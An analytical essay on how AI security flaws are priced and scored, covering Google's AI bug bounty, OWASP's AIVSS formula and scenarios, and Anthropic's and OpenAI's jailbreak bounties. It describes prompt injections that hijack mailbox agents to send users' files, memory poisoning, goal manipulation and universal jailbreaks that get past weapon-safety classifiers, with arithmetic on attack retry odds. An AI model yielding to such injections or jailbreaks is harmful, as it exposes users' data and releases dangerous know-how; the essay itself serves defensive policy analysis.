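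In 2025 Google said that a reward programme isn't the right format for content, because its purpose is to get security and abuse reports directly to Google and reward them quickly. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from a year earlier, gives more detailed reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so eliminating them may be infeasible.

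The strongest of these reasons is that jailbreaks are hard to tell apart. A bounty needs a rule for duplicates, and two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. But this is a reason not to pay for each jailbreak, and it doesn't affect how severe any one of them is. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session overlooks harm to people outside it.

The supply of prompt injections is also unlimited, yet Google pays for reports of them. One possible defence of the distinction is that Google can limit the damage from an injection without changing the model, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends a file. It has fewer such options when the text itself is harmful, though it can still filter the model's output.

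Google wrote in its own post that academics and bug hunters had consistently told it to "do more", and specifically to include jailbreaks. It agreed that jailbreaks have real negative effects and planned grants for selected researchers to study them, partly to develop objective ways to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. The new programme still excluded jailbreaks when it opened a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks, so the obstacles can be overcome.

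The flaws Google does accept can also be hard to reproduce. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, later training can make a flaw disappear and come back, and even an unchanged model may not repeat itself. Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour even from a clear report with a video. They then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts. As a result, a researcher can lose the whole reward, however severe the flaw is.

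### How far a price measures severity

The rewards in the flagship column rank the categories in a reasonable order of severity. Taking over someone's account is generally worse than leaking their data, and both are worse than interrupting their service. The amounts indicate at most the order of severity, so although a rogue action pays four times as much as phishing enablement, it isn't necessarily four times as severe.

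Comparisons between tables are much less reliable than comparisons within one. Under its web services rules, Google pays $50,000 for an ordinary flaw that leaks highly sensitive personal information from one of its most critical domains, while a leak through an AI feature earns at most $15,000 before multipliers. Part of the gap may reflect severity, because an ordinary access flaw may let an attacker go through one customer record after another, while an injection has to reach each victim. An attack that runs code in a logged-in victim's browser is more like an injection, and Google pays $20,000 for one on its most critical domains, the same as for a rogue action.

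Google's reward for model theft is harder to explain. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical. Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of it, a quarter of what it pays for a rogue action, although in 2023 it said that protecting its models was a high priority. Google may consider harm to its users worse than harm to itself, or it may not expect many outsiders to succeed, but the reward alone doesn't show which.

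Google's changes to its other bounties in 2026 show that a reward can change while severity stays the same. In May, the company revised its Android and Chrome rewards to favour flaws that are difficult for automated AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). It ended extra payments for running code in the part of Chrome that displays web pages, although the flaws that allow this had not become less dangerous. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that the reward for a single report may fall while the total for 2026 should rise.

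Too many reports can also end rewards altogether. Google has stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open source programme because invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, even if the flaw is serious, and duplicate reports have reached 15 times their 2023 level, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*.

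Since June 2023, Google has offered temporary bonuses for chosen products, which its *Bonus Awards Rules* describe as a way to encourage research into them. These bonuses can add 75 per cent to a web services reward. Live events also pay well. In its first year of accepting AI reports, Google received over 140 and paid a little more than $50,000, or roughly $360 per report. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, researchers at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 per report. The Tokyo flaws may well have been more severe on average, but the totals don't show how much of the difference comes from severity and how much from having selected researchers work on chosen targets.

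For all of 2025, TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the AI VRP and $890,000 for all AI-related rewards, while SecurityWeek attributes the full $890,000 to the AI VRP. The $890,000 is about 5 per cent of what Google paid out.

Google will automatically disclose reports submitted to its web services programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. This should let outsiders compare flaws with the rewards paid for them, which is difficult now. If Google extended the rule to AI reports, a good report of the Gmail leak would earn $15,000 and become public, while a poorly written report of the same leak would earn $7,500 and stay private.

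## OWASP's AIVSS: a CVSS score raised for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) can rate flaws in anyone's AI agent, whereas Microsoft and Google rate reports about their own products. An agent is a model that plans its own steps and acts through software tools. AIVSS comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security flaws in web applications. An analyst takes a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to how much freedom, reach and memory the agent has.

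OWASP published the newest version, 0.8, jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a business that writes a standard for AI agents. Ken Huang, who leads the project, announced it on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a blog summary of a conference presentation, the project expected to reach version 1.0 in 2026. It doesn't appear to have reached it as of early October.

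OWASP raises the score because an agent can make an ordinary flaw more damaging. Its example is SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips database commands into an input field. The flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, and wants it to score higher there.

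### Ten factors and two formulas

The analyst rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP's criteria come to this:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
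| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Uses natural language to answer questions, not to act | Prompts directly drive its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Logs are partial | Nobody can trace why it acted |
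| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

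The ten values add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The last two inputs are multipliers. The threat multiplier (ThM) depends on whether an exploit exists, and the mitigation factor depends on how well the operator's controls work.

| Multiplier | Value | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 1.00 | Attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Threat | 0.97 (default) | Working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
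| Threat | 0.50 | Nobody knows of an exploit |
| Mitigation | 1.00 (default) | Controls are absent or ineffective |
| Mitigation | 0.83 | Controls exist but are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks |
| Mitigation | 0.67 | Controls are effective, validated and consistently enforced |

OWASP sets the proof-of-concept value almost as high as the value for active attacks because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and need no programming. It also expects attackers to use AI to turn published descriptions into working exploits.

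The analyst first calculates the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). Despite its name, this is only the agentic uplift, the amount to add to the CVSS score:

`AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM`

The final score adds the uplift and applies the mitigation factor:

`AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor`

The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, so High starts at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores as input, so the Copilot flaw CVE-2026-26133, which Microsoft scored 7.1 under version 3.1, would need a new score before AIVSS could rate it.

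### Two scored examples

OWASP applies the method to ten scenarios, one for each security risk it considers core to agents. In the goal manipulation scenario, an attacker uses a series of prompts to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant starts to give inaccurate results, and the monitoring system doesn't detect this. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low) because OWASP rates the attack as complex and the losses of confidentiality and integrity as Low.

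The agent scores 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the rest, so its factors sum to 6.5. A proof of concept exists, so the threat multiplier is 0.97.

- The gap between the CVSS score and 10 is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
- The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
- The total is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08.
- With no effective mitigation, the total stays the same and rounds to 7.1, which is High.

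Partial mitigation would lower the score to 5.9 and strong mitigation to 4.7, both Medium. With no known exploit and no mitigation, the score would also be 4.7.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. OWASP scores self-modification as 1 because the assistant "updates its own goal state", but OWASP's criteria reserve a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A 0.5 would make the factor sum 6.0 and the score 6.7, or Medium. OWASP also marks user interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but CVSS uses that metric for a person other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the CVSS score.

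In the memory manipulation scenario, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a company's public relations agent searches for background. The agent then leaks internal information. The employee needs high privileges and access to the internal network, so the CVSS score is 5.8. The factor sum is 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. The final score is 8.9, the top of the High range.

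If attackers began exploiting the flaw, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score to 9.0, which is Critical. Raising any one factor by half a point would also make the rating Critical. OWASP gives this agent 0.5 for tools, for non-determinism and for multi-agent interaction, and another analyst could reasonably choose 1 for any of them.

### What the formula does to a CVSS score

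The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging. Let *k* stand for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then:

`(1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10`

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. The more capable the agent, the more weight goes to the 10 and the less the flaw itself affects the score. For the online assistant, *k* is about 0.63, so any difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to 37 per cent of its size. The table gives the results for three agents, assuming a proof of concept and no mitigation.

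| Factor sum | CVSS 0.0 | CVSS 2.0 | CVSS 5.0 | CVSS 8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |

A flaw with a low CVSS score can therefore overtake one with a much higher score. The assistant's flaw rises from 2.1 to 7.1, while a flaw in a simple chatbot with a factor sum of 2.0 rises from 6.0 to 6.8, one severity band lower. OWASP presents this reordering as a feature and tells analysts to prioritise by AIVSS ranking instead of CVSS.

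A flaw can overtake one with a higher CVSS score only if the two have different factor sums or threat multipliers. OWASP's criteria describe the agent, which suggests that every flaw in one agent should get the same factor sum. The formula would then narrow the gaps between flaws with equally mature exploits but keep their order. However, OWASP calls the AARS "vulnerability-specific", and it gave the online assistant 0 for tools because no tool access was relevant to the scenario. If so, two flaws in the same agent can have different sums, and the analyst has to judge which capabilities matter to each.

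OWASP's own ten scenarios show how far the scores move:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration exploitation (taking over an agent that directs others) | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Supply chain (a compromised software library) | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
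| Identity impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Untraceability (missing logs) | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

AIVSS ranks the ten risks in nearly the same order as CVSS. The only reversal is that cascading failures moves above identity impersonation. But CVSS spreads the risks over all four severity bands, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The AIVSS bands are therefore less useful to a security team deciding what to fix first, at least for agents as capable as these.

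OWASP adopted the CVSS bands for consistency, but says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS scores. Many companies set repair deadlines by band. A company that applied its deadline for Critical flaws to both kinds of score would put flaws in agents ahead of most flaws in its other software, even if no one had decided to.

The formula may also count the same danger twice. OWASP tells analysts to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools and connections when they choose the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems. The same reach then adds points under the factors for tools and multi-agent interaction. In the tool misuse scenario, the agent's link to internal development systems raises all three subsequent-system metrics and both factors. The effect on the score is small here because a CVSS score of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 to add, but it would be larger for a flaw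 in the middle of the scale.

### The mitigation factor

The AIVSS total before mitigation can't exceed 10, so strong mitigation caps the final score at 6.7 (Medium) and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3 (High). If an agent's operator can show strong controls, none of the agent's flaws can be rated High or Critical, however severe they would be if the controls failed.

Partial mitigation is much easier to claim than strong mitigation, which has demanding requirements. Partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has tested against a realistic attack, and one such control is enough to rule out a Critical rating.

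OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but mitigation can bring the AIVSS score below it. The compromised software library has a CVSS score of 9.3 and an AIVSS score of 9.7, which strong mitigation reduces to 6.5. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a proof of concept, strong mitigation brings the AIVSS score below the CVSS score for any flaw with a CVSS score above about 5.6. Below that level, the uplift outweighs the reduction. In the goal manipulation scenario, for example, the mitigated score of 4.7 is still more than twice the CVSS score of 2.1.

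Protections can reasonably lower a score, and they do so under CVSS too, but a CVSS analyst has to say which metric each protection changes. Under AIVSS, the analyst chooses one of three levels of protection, which leaves the whole score unchanged or lowers it by 17 or 33 per cent.

OWASP stops at 0.67 because, it argues, no control can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. This argument concerns the uplift, but the factor also reduces the part of the score that comes from CVSS. If OWASP applied the factor only to the uplift, the compromised library would score 9.6, and the final score could never fall below the CVSS score.

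Analysts also have to decide where to record a given control. If the assistant that emails its user's files to a stranger has a CVSS score of 7.0 and a factor sum of 5.0, its AIVSS score is 8.5 with a proof of concept and no mitigation. Suppose the developer then makes the assistant ask the user before it sends any message. If the analyst records this as a loss of autonomy, the factor sum falls to 4.0 and the AIVSS score to 8.2. Recording it as strong mitigation lowers the score to 5.7, and doing both lowers it to 5.5. OWASP doesn't say which is right, and following its advice to limit what agents can do lowers the score much less than a favourable judgement about mitigation does.

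### The warning about ordinal scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the distances between them have no fixed meaning. It therefore advises analysts not to average the scores of different flaws, and to use the severity band rather than the exact score. For example, it says to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because they fall in different bands.

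This is sound advice about the results, but the formula doesn't follow it. Dividing the factor sum by 10 averages ten ordinal ratings, which treats two half-marks as worth one full mark. For example, an agent that acts alone in production with read-only tools gets 1 for autonomy and tools combined, and so does an agent that acts alone only in a sandbox, with tightly limited tools. OWASP's criteria don't show that these agents are equally dangerous.

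The formula also subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and treats the remainder as the amount of risk that can still be added. That makes sense only if equal differences in CVSS scores represent equal differences in severity, and they mostly don't, because CVSS scores are close to ordinal too.

The AIVSS ranking of two flaws can depend on how FIRST spaced the CVSS scores. The assistant's flaw (CVSS 2.1) currently has a higher AIVSS score than the chatbot's (CVSS 6.0), 7.1 to 6.8. Suppose FIRST had spaced its scores differently, keeping every flaw in the same order and band, so that the assistant's flaw scored 1.0 and the chatbot's 6.9. The AIVSS scores would then be 6.7 for the assistant and 7.5 for the chatbot, and the two would swap order and bands. Reading only the band doesn't solve the problem, because the band depends on the same score.

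A defender could reply that every practical scoring system takes such liberties and should be judged by whether its ratings match expert judgement. FIRST based CVSS 4.0 scores on expert comparisons, but OWASP hasn't yet done so for AIVSS. It calls the 0.67 multiplier a "provisional anchor" agreed among the designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. It gives reasons but no data for the other multipliers.

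Version 0.8 compares the formula with expert opinion only once, and the two disagree. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten risks. They put access control violation first, followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. The formula puts those three in joint third, seventh and last place. Goal manipulation may have come last because the formula rated one mild example of it, while the contributors had the whole category in mind. If the manipulated assistant had leaked a customer database, its CVSS score would have been much higher. The contributors' average scores also spanned only 31 per cent of the available range, so their ranking may not be very firm.

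OWASP is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for agents. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in an action, such as fixing a flaw immediately, instead of a score. OWASP intends the agent version to complement AIVSS, with the AIVSS severity band as one input to the decision. The last step would then avoid arithmetic on ordinal values, but the band would still come from the AIVSS formula.

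### From the early draft to version 0.8

OWASP's early draft, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, focused on language models and cloud services rather than agents. The security vendor Precize says version 0.5 uses metrics such as model robustness, data sensitivity and ethical implications, along with a multiplier for the model's complexity. That version doesn't use them, so they probably come from the early draft.

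Version 0.5 came out on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), an entry in an index of AI standards. In it, OWASP turned to agents and introduced ten factors, nine of which survive in some form. Version 0.8 replaced the tenth, goal-driven planning, with the use of natural language. The formula was an average:

`AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × ThM`

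In this version, the AARS was the sum of the factors. The threat multiplier applied to the whole score and was 0.91 for a flaw with no known exploit, compared with 0.50 today.

Averaging meant that a low factor sum pulled down the score of a severe flaw. The compromised library had a factor sum of 1.0 because the attack was conventional and the agent was only its victim. It therefore scored 5.0, although it gave the attacker complete control of the machine. OWASP defended this at the time, saying the low sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score".

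Version 0.8 scores the same scenario at 9.7. Most of the difference comes from the new formula, which would give 9.4 even with the old factor sum. But OWASP also raised the factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5 without changing the attack. For example, it raised non-determinism from 0 to 1 because the planted code might activate unpredictably. The score for goal manipulation rose from 3.0 to 7.1, partly because its factor sum went from 4.0 to 6.5. Across the ten scenarios, version 0.5 produced no Critical ratings, four High, five Medium and one Low.

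Both formulas are still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol (a set of rules for purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf), uses version 0.5, although it came out in August, five months after version 0.8. One of its threats has a CVSS score of 8.3. In it, an attacker corrupts what the agent reads before the user signs for a purchase. Under the old formula, a flaw with that score needs a factor sum of at least 6.5 to be rated High, and a sum of 6.5 gives 7.2. Under the new formula, the same inputs give 9.4, which is Critical. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

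### The case for AIVSS

Huang argued in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, his announcement of version 0.5, that traditional scoring systems were designed for conventional software and struggle with agents. This is true of the CVSS Base score in one important respect, because its metrics account for an agent's memory and its ability to act without approval only through the damage that an analyst foresees. An analyst who goes through AIVSS's ten factors may notice a danger that the CVSS metrics wouldn't bring to mind.

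OWASP's report format records each factor separately, so a developer can see, for example, that an agent scored High because it remembers instructions between sessions, and can shorten its memory. When a flaw has a low CVSS score but a large uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw. This is often sensible for prompt injection, because limiting the damage is easier than preventing the attack.

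OWASP adds that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk" in such cases, which is true of the formula. If a patch reduced the CVSS score of the assistant's flaw from 2.1 to 0.0, the AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3. But a flaw that does no damage shouldn't be rated Medium. The uplift seems to measure how dangerous it would be if anything at all went wrong with the agent.

OWASP also wants companies to use AIVSS to decide how much testing an agent needs before release, and to repeat the assessment whenever the agent gains new tools or memory. A measure of the agent's overall power is appropriate for those decisions, but it is less suitable for ranking individual flaws, particularly several flaws in the same agent.

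OWASP says that version 0.8 takes account of more than 1,000 public comments. Its review board includes people from the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic and several large organisations that use AI. OWASP kept the three-point scale simple so that different analysts would reach the same answer, but it changed its own factor sum for the compromised library, which suggests that the scale leaves plenty of room for judgement.

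### Scoring a jailbreak

AIVSS can rate a jailbreak that leads an agent to harm a system. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gets a data analysis agent to drop its restrictions and then obtains password hashes (scrambled versions of users' passwords) from a database. Because the attacker has stolen data, the flaw has a CVSS score, which the analyst can raise.

A jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer has a CVSS score of 0.0. An analyst could stop there, since there is nothing to amplify, but the formula also works with a CVSS score of zero, and OWASP's report format accepts one. If the chatbot gets 0.5 each for language, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, 0 for everything else, and there is a proof of concept, the result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 1.9, which is Low. AIVSS has no equivalent of the None rating that CVSS uses for 0.0.

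AIVSS scores a jailbreak of the simple chatbot at 1.9 whether it produces insults or usable instructions for a chemical weapon, because the score depends only on the chatbot. The same insults from an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 would score 7.3, or High, far above the chatbot's weapon instructions.

The analyst might instead claim that the jailbreak causes a Low loss of integrity. OWASP's goal manipulation scenario is a partial precedent, because OWASP counts inaccurate results that way there. In that scenario, though, the assistant remembered its altered goal between sessions, while an ordinary jailbreak ends with the conversation. If the analyst accepted the argument anyway and the chatbot required a company login, the CVSS vector would be the same as in OWASP's scenario about missing logs, which scores 5.3. The AIVSS score would then be 6.2 instead of 1.9, but it would still be the same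 for the insults and the weapon.

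## How Anthropic and OpenAI price jailbreaks

CVSS and AIVSS give a chatbot jailbreak the same score whether it yields insults or instructions for a weapon, and Google pays nothing for either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do pay for some jailbreaks that yield weapon instructions. Their bounty terms give researchers a test that the technique has to pass and a payment amount, but no severity bands.

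### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The technique must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which use a written list of principles to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), date from 16 March.

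Researchers who join receive a set of harmful biological questions, and their technique has to get Claude to answer them. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. It wants only jailbreaks that reveal "substantial amounts of harmful information", and it alone decides which ones do. A technique that draws out a usable procedure can therefore earn much more than one that draws out textbook generalities, even if both work on every question. Because the rubric is internal, researchers can't tell in advance whether precise answers to half the questions would earn more than vague answers to all of them.

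The technique also has to be novel. This rule excludes duplicates, which were one of Google's reasons for not paying for jailbreaks, but it can mean that the payment doesn't match the danger. A technique that people already trade on a forum is more likely to hurt somebody than one known only to a single researcher, and CVSS accounts for this with its Exploit Maturity metric. Under Anthropic's terms the forum technique presumably earns nothing, even though Anthropic says it also wants the programme to be the central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

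Anyone can apply, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Successful applicants get an invitation through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive and pay for bug reports, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can then test a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, with its live classifiers, for free.

Earlier rounds paid less and covered more subjects. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000, to invited researchers only, for universal jailbreaks in CBRN and cybersecurity, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. At that time Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". The maximum rose to $25,000 in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on an unreleased version of the classifiers.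 That round covered CBRN weapons but not cybersecurity, and the current questions are only about biology.

### OpenAI's biological challenge

OpenAI started paying for jailbreaks later than Anthropic. In July 2024 it still told researchers that it would not pay for reports about its models' behaviour. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

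OpenAI opened its own that same month. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked experienced researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI repeated the challenge for GPT-5 that August. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, had five questions. One prompt had to get answers to all five, starting from an empty conversation and without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first researcher to do this would receive $25,000.

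On 9 July 2026 the bounty became a permanent private programme, and OpenAI (2026) doubled the award to $50,000. The programme added the new model, GPT-5.6, and kept GPT-5.5 in scope until 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, need a ChatGPT account, and sign an NDA if accepted. The higher award applied to both models, so a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was worth twice as much on 9 July as the day before, although it would have done the same harm.

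| Terms from | Developer and target | Questions | Top award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | CBRN and cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, unreleased classifiers | CBRN | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Ten, biological and chemical | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, live classifiers | A biological set | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five, biological | $25,000 |
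| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | A fixed biological challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI pays its full award only if a prompt gets every question answered. Suppose a prompt gets an answer to any one question 80 per cent of the time, and the questions are equally hard and independent of one another. It would get all five answers in a single pass 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and all ten answers to a set of ten questions only 11 per cent of the time. A real attacker doesn't need every answer in one pass, because he can ask again whenever the model refuses. If a prompt never gets past the fifth question, the researcher can hope only for one of the smaller awards that OpenAI gives at its discretion, however useful the other four answers would be to someone making a weapon.

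### What the price depends on

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offers $25,000 to the first researcher to clear all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. The model gives the same ten answers in both cases, so the extra $15,000 is for finding a single prompt that works on every question.

Paying so much for breadth is arguably reasonable. A single prompt that gets a model to answer questions across a whole subject will probably also work on questions outside the test, and anyone who gets hold of it can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each step. Making a weapon also requires answers to many questions, so a technique that gets only one of them answered may not help much.

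A narrow jailbreak can still be very harmful. For example, a jailbreak might get detailed help with a chemical weapon but work only for that weapon. It wouldn't qualify for Anthropic's bounty, which is for universal techniques and uses biological questions. OpenAI's 2025 challenges included chemical questions, but the company describes its current one as a biosafety challenge. The researcher who reported the jailbreak might get a discretionary award, or nothing.

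A jailbreak's domain matters at least as much as its breadth. Neither company's biological programme would pay for a technique that made a model produce racial slurs in reply to any request, even though the technique would be completely universal.

Nine of the eleven CVSS Base metrics have the same values for every jailbreak of a public chatbot, so they can't make one jailbreak's price differ from another's. The other two are Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. Having to get past built-in defences lowers a CVSS score through Attack Complexity, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pay only for techniques that do get past them. Attack Requirements is the closest CVSS comes to a measure of reliability, which OpenAI treats very differently in its other safety programme.

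### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers these areas:

- Agents, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, and cases where an agent carries out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning.
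- Account and platform integrity, such as ways to evade a ban or get round the controls against automated use.

OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope and directs people who find one to its private campaigns. It won't pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may still consider a flaw outside the listed areas if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

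The top award in OpenAI's abuse and safety program is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher must be able to reproduce a high-severity problem consistently and report clear steps or mitigations. OpenAI has discretion over all amounts. For the mailbox assistant that sends its user's files to a stranger, $7,500 is slightly less than Microsoft pays for a complete report of a Critical prompt injection, and half of what Google pays for a good report of a data leak from Gmail.

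OpenAI's bug bounty depends partly on whether a flaw has a fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that the purpose is to reward bug fixes and that "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This makes sense for a company that wants a list of things to repair, but it is an odd measure of severity, because a dangerous flaw that nobody knows how to fix is at least as bad as one that is easy to fix.

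### The half-the-time rule

For hijacked agents (third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration), OpenAI adds in its announcement that the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". The programme's rules call for consistent reproducibility in the other categories.

The rule excludes attacks that are nearly sure to work if the attacker keeps trying. For example, a technique that succeeds on 40 per cent of tries has a 0.6 chance of failing once and a 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, chance of failing five times in a row. It therefore has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* tries, the chance of at least one success is `1 − (1 − p)^n`.

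| Success rate per try | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (fails the rule) | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% (fails the rule) | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% (passes) | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

After five tries, the technique that fails the rule is only five points behind the one that passes, and with two more tries it catches up.

This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, and they may not be. The technique might always work on 40 per cent of mailboxes, because of how their owners have set up the assistant, and never on the others. Sending five emails to one victim would then be no better than sending one. But an attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets can email five people instead, and his chance of getting into at least one mailbox is again 92 per cent. If he emails a thousand people, he can expect to get into about 400 mailboxes,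 or about 50 with the injection that works once in twenty tries.

A stronger defence of the rule is that each failed email gives a filter or a suspicious recipient another chance to notice the attack, so an attack that needs ten tries is riskier for the attacker than one that needs two. OpenAI's engineers also have to confirm the flaw and later check that their fix worked, which is hard when the flaw rarely appears, as Google's staff have found. These are good reasons to ask for some evidence of reliability, but they don't justify setting the threshold at half.

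The 50 per cent threshold is also hard to apply reliably, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't set the number of attempts. A technique that works 40 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and so appearing to pass. A technique that works 60 per cent of the time should pass, but it has a 17 per cent chance of failing the same test. With a hundred attempts, the 40 per cent technique would pass only about 3 per cent of the time, but few people will run that many.

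OpenAI may not apply the number strictly. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the programme's detailed rules as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", as long as the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. Under that wording, a technique that empties people's mailboxes 40 per cent of the time could qualify, and greater impact could make up for lower reliability, as in Google's old table of impact and probability. It isn't clear which text takes precedence if they conflict.

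The post calls 50 per cent "far too high of a burden" and gives the example of terrorists who need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That reasoning holds for jailbreaks, but this programme doesn't cover them. For hijacked agents, the number of possible victims is the better argument against the 50 per cent requirement.

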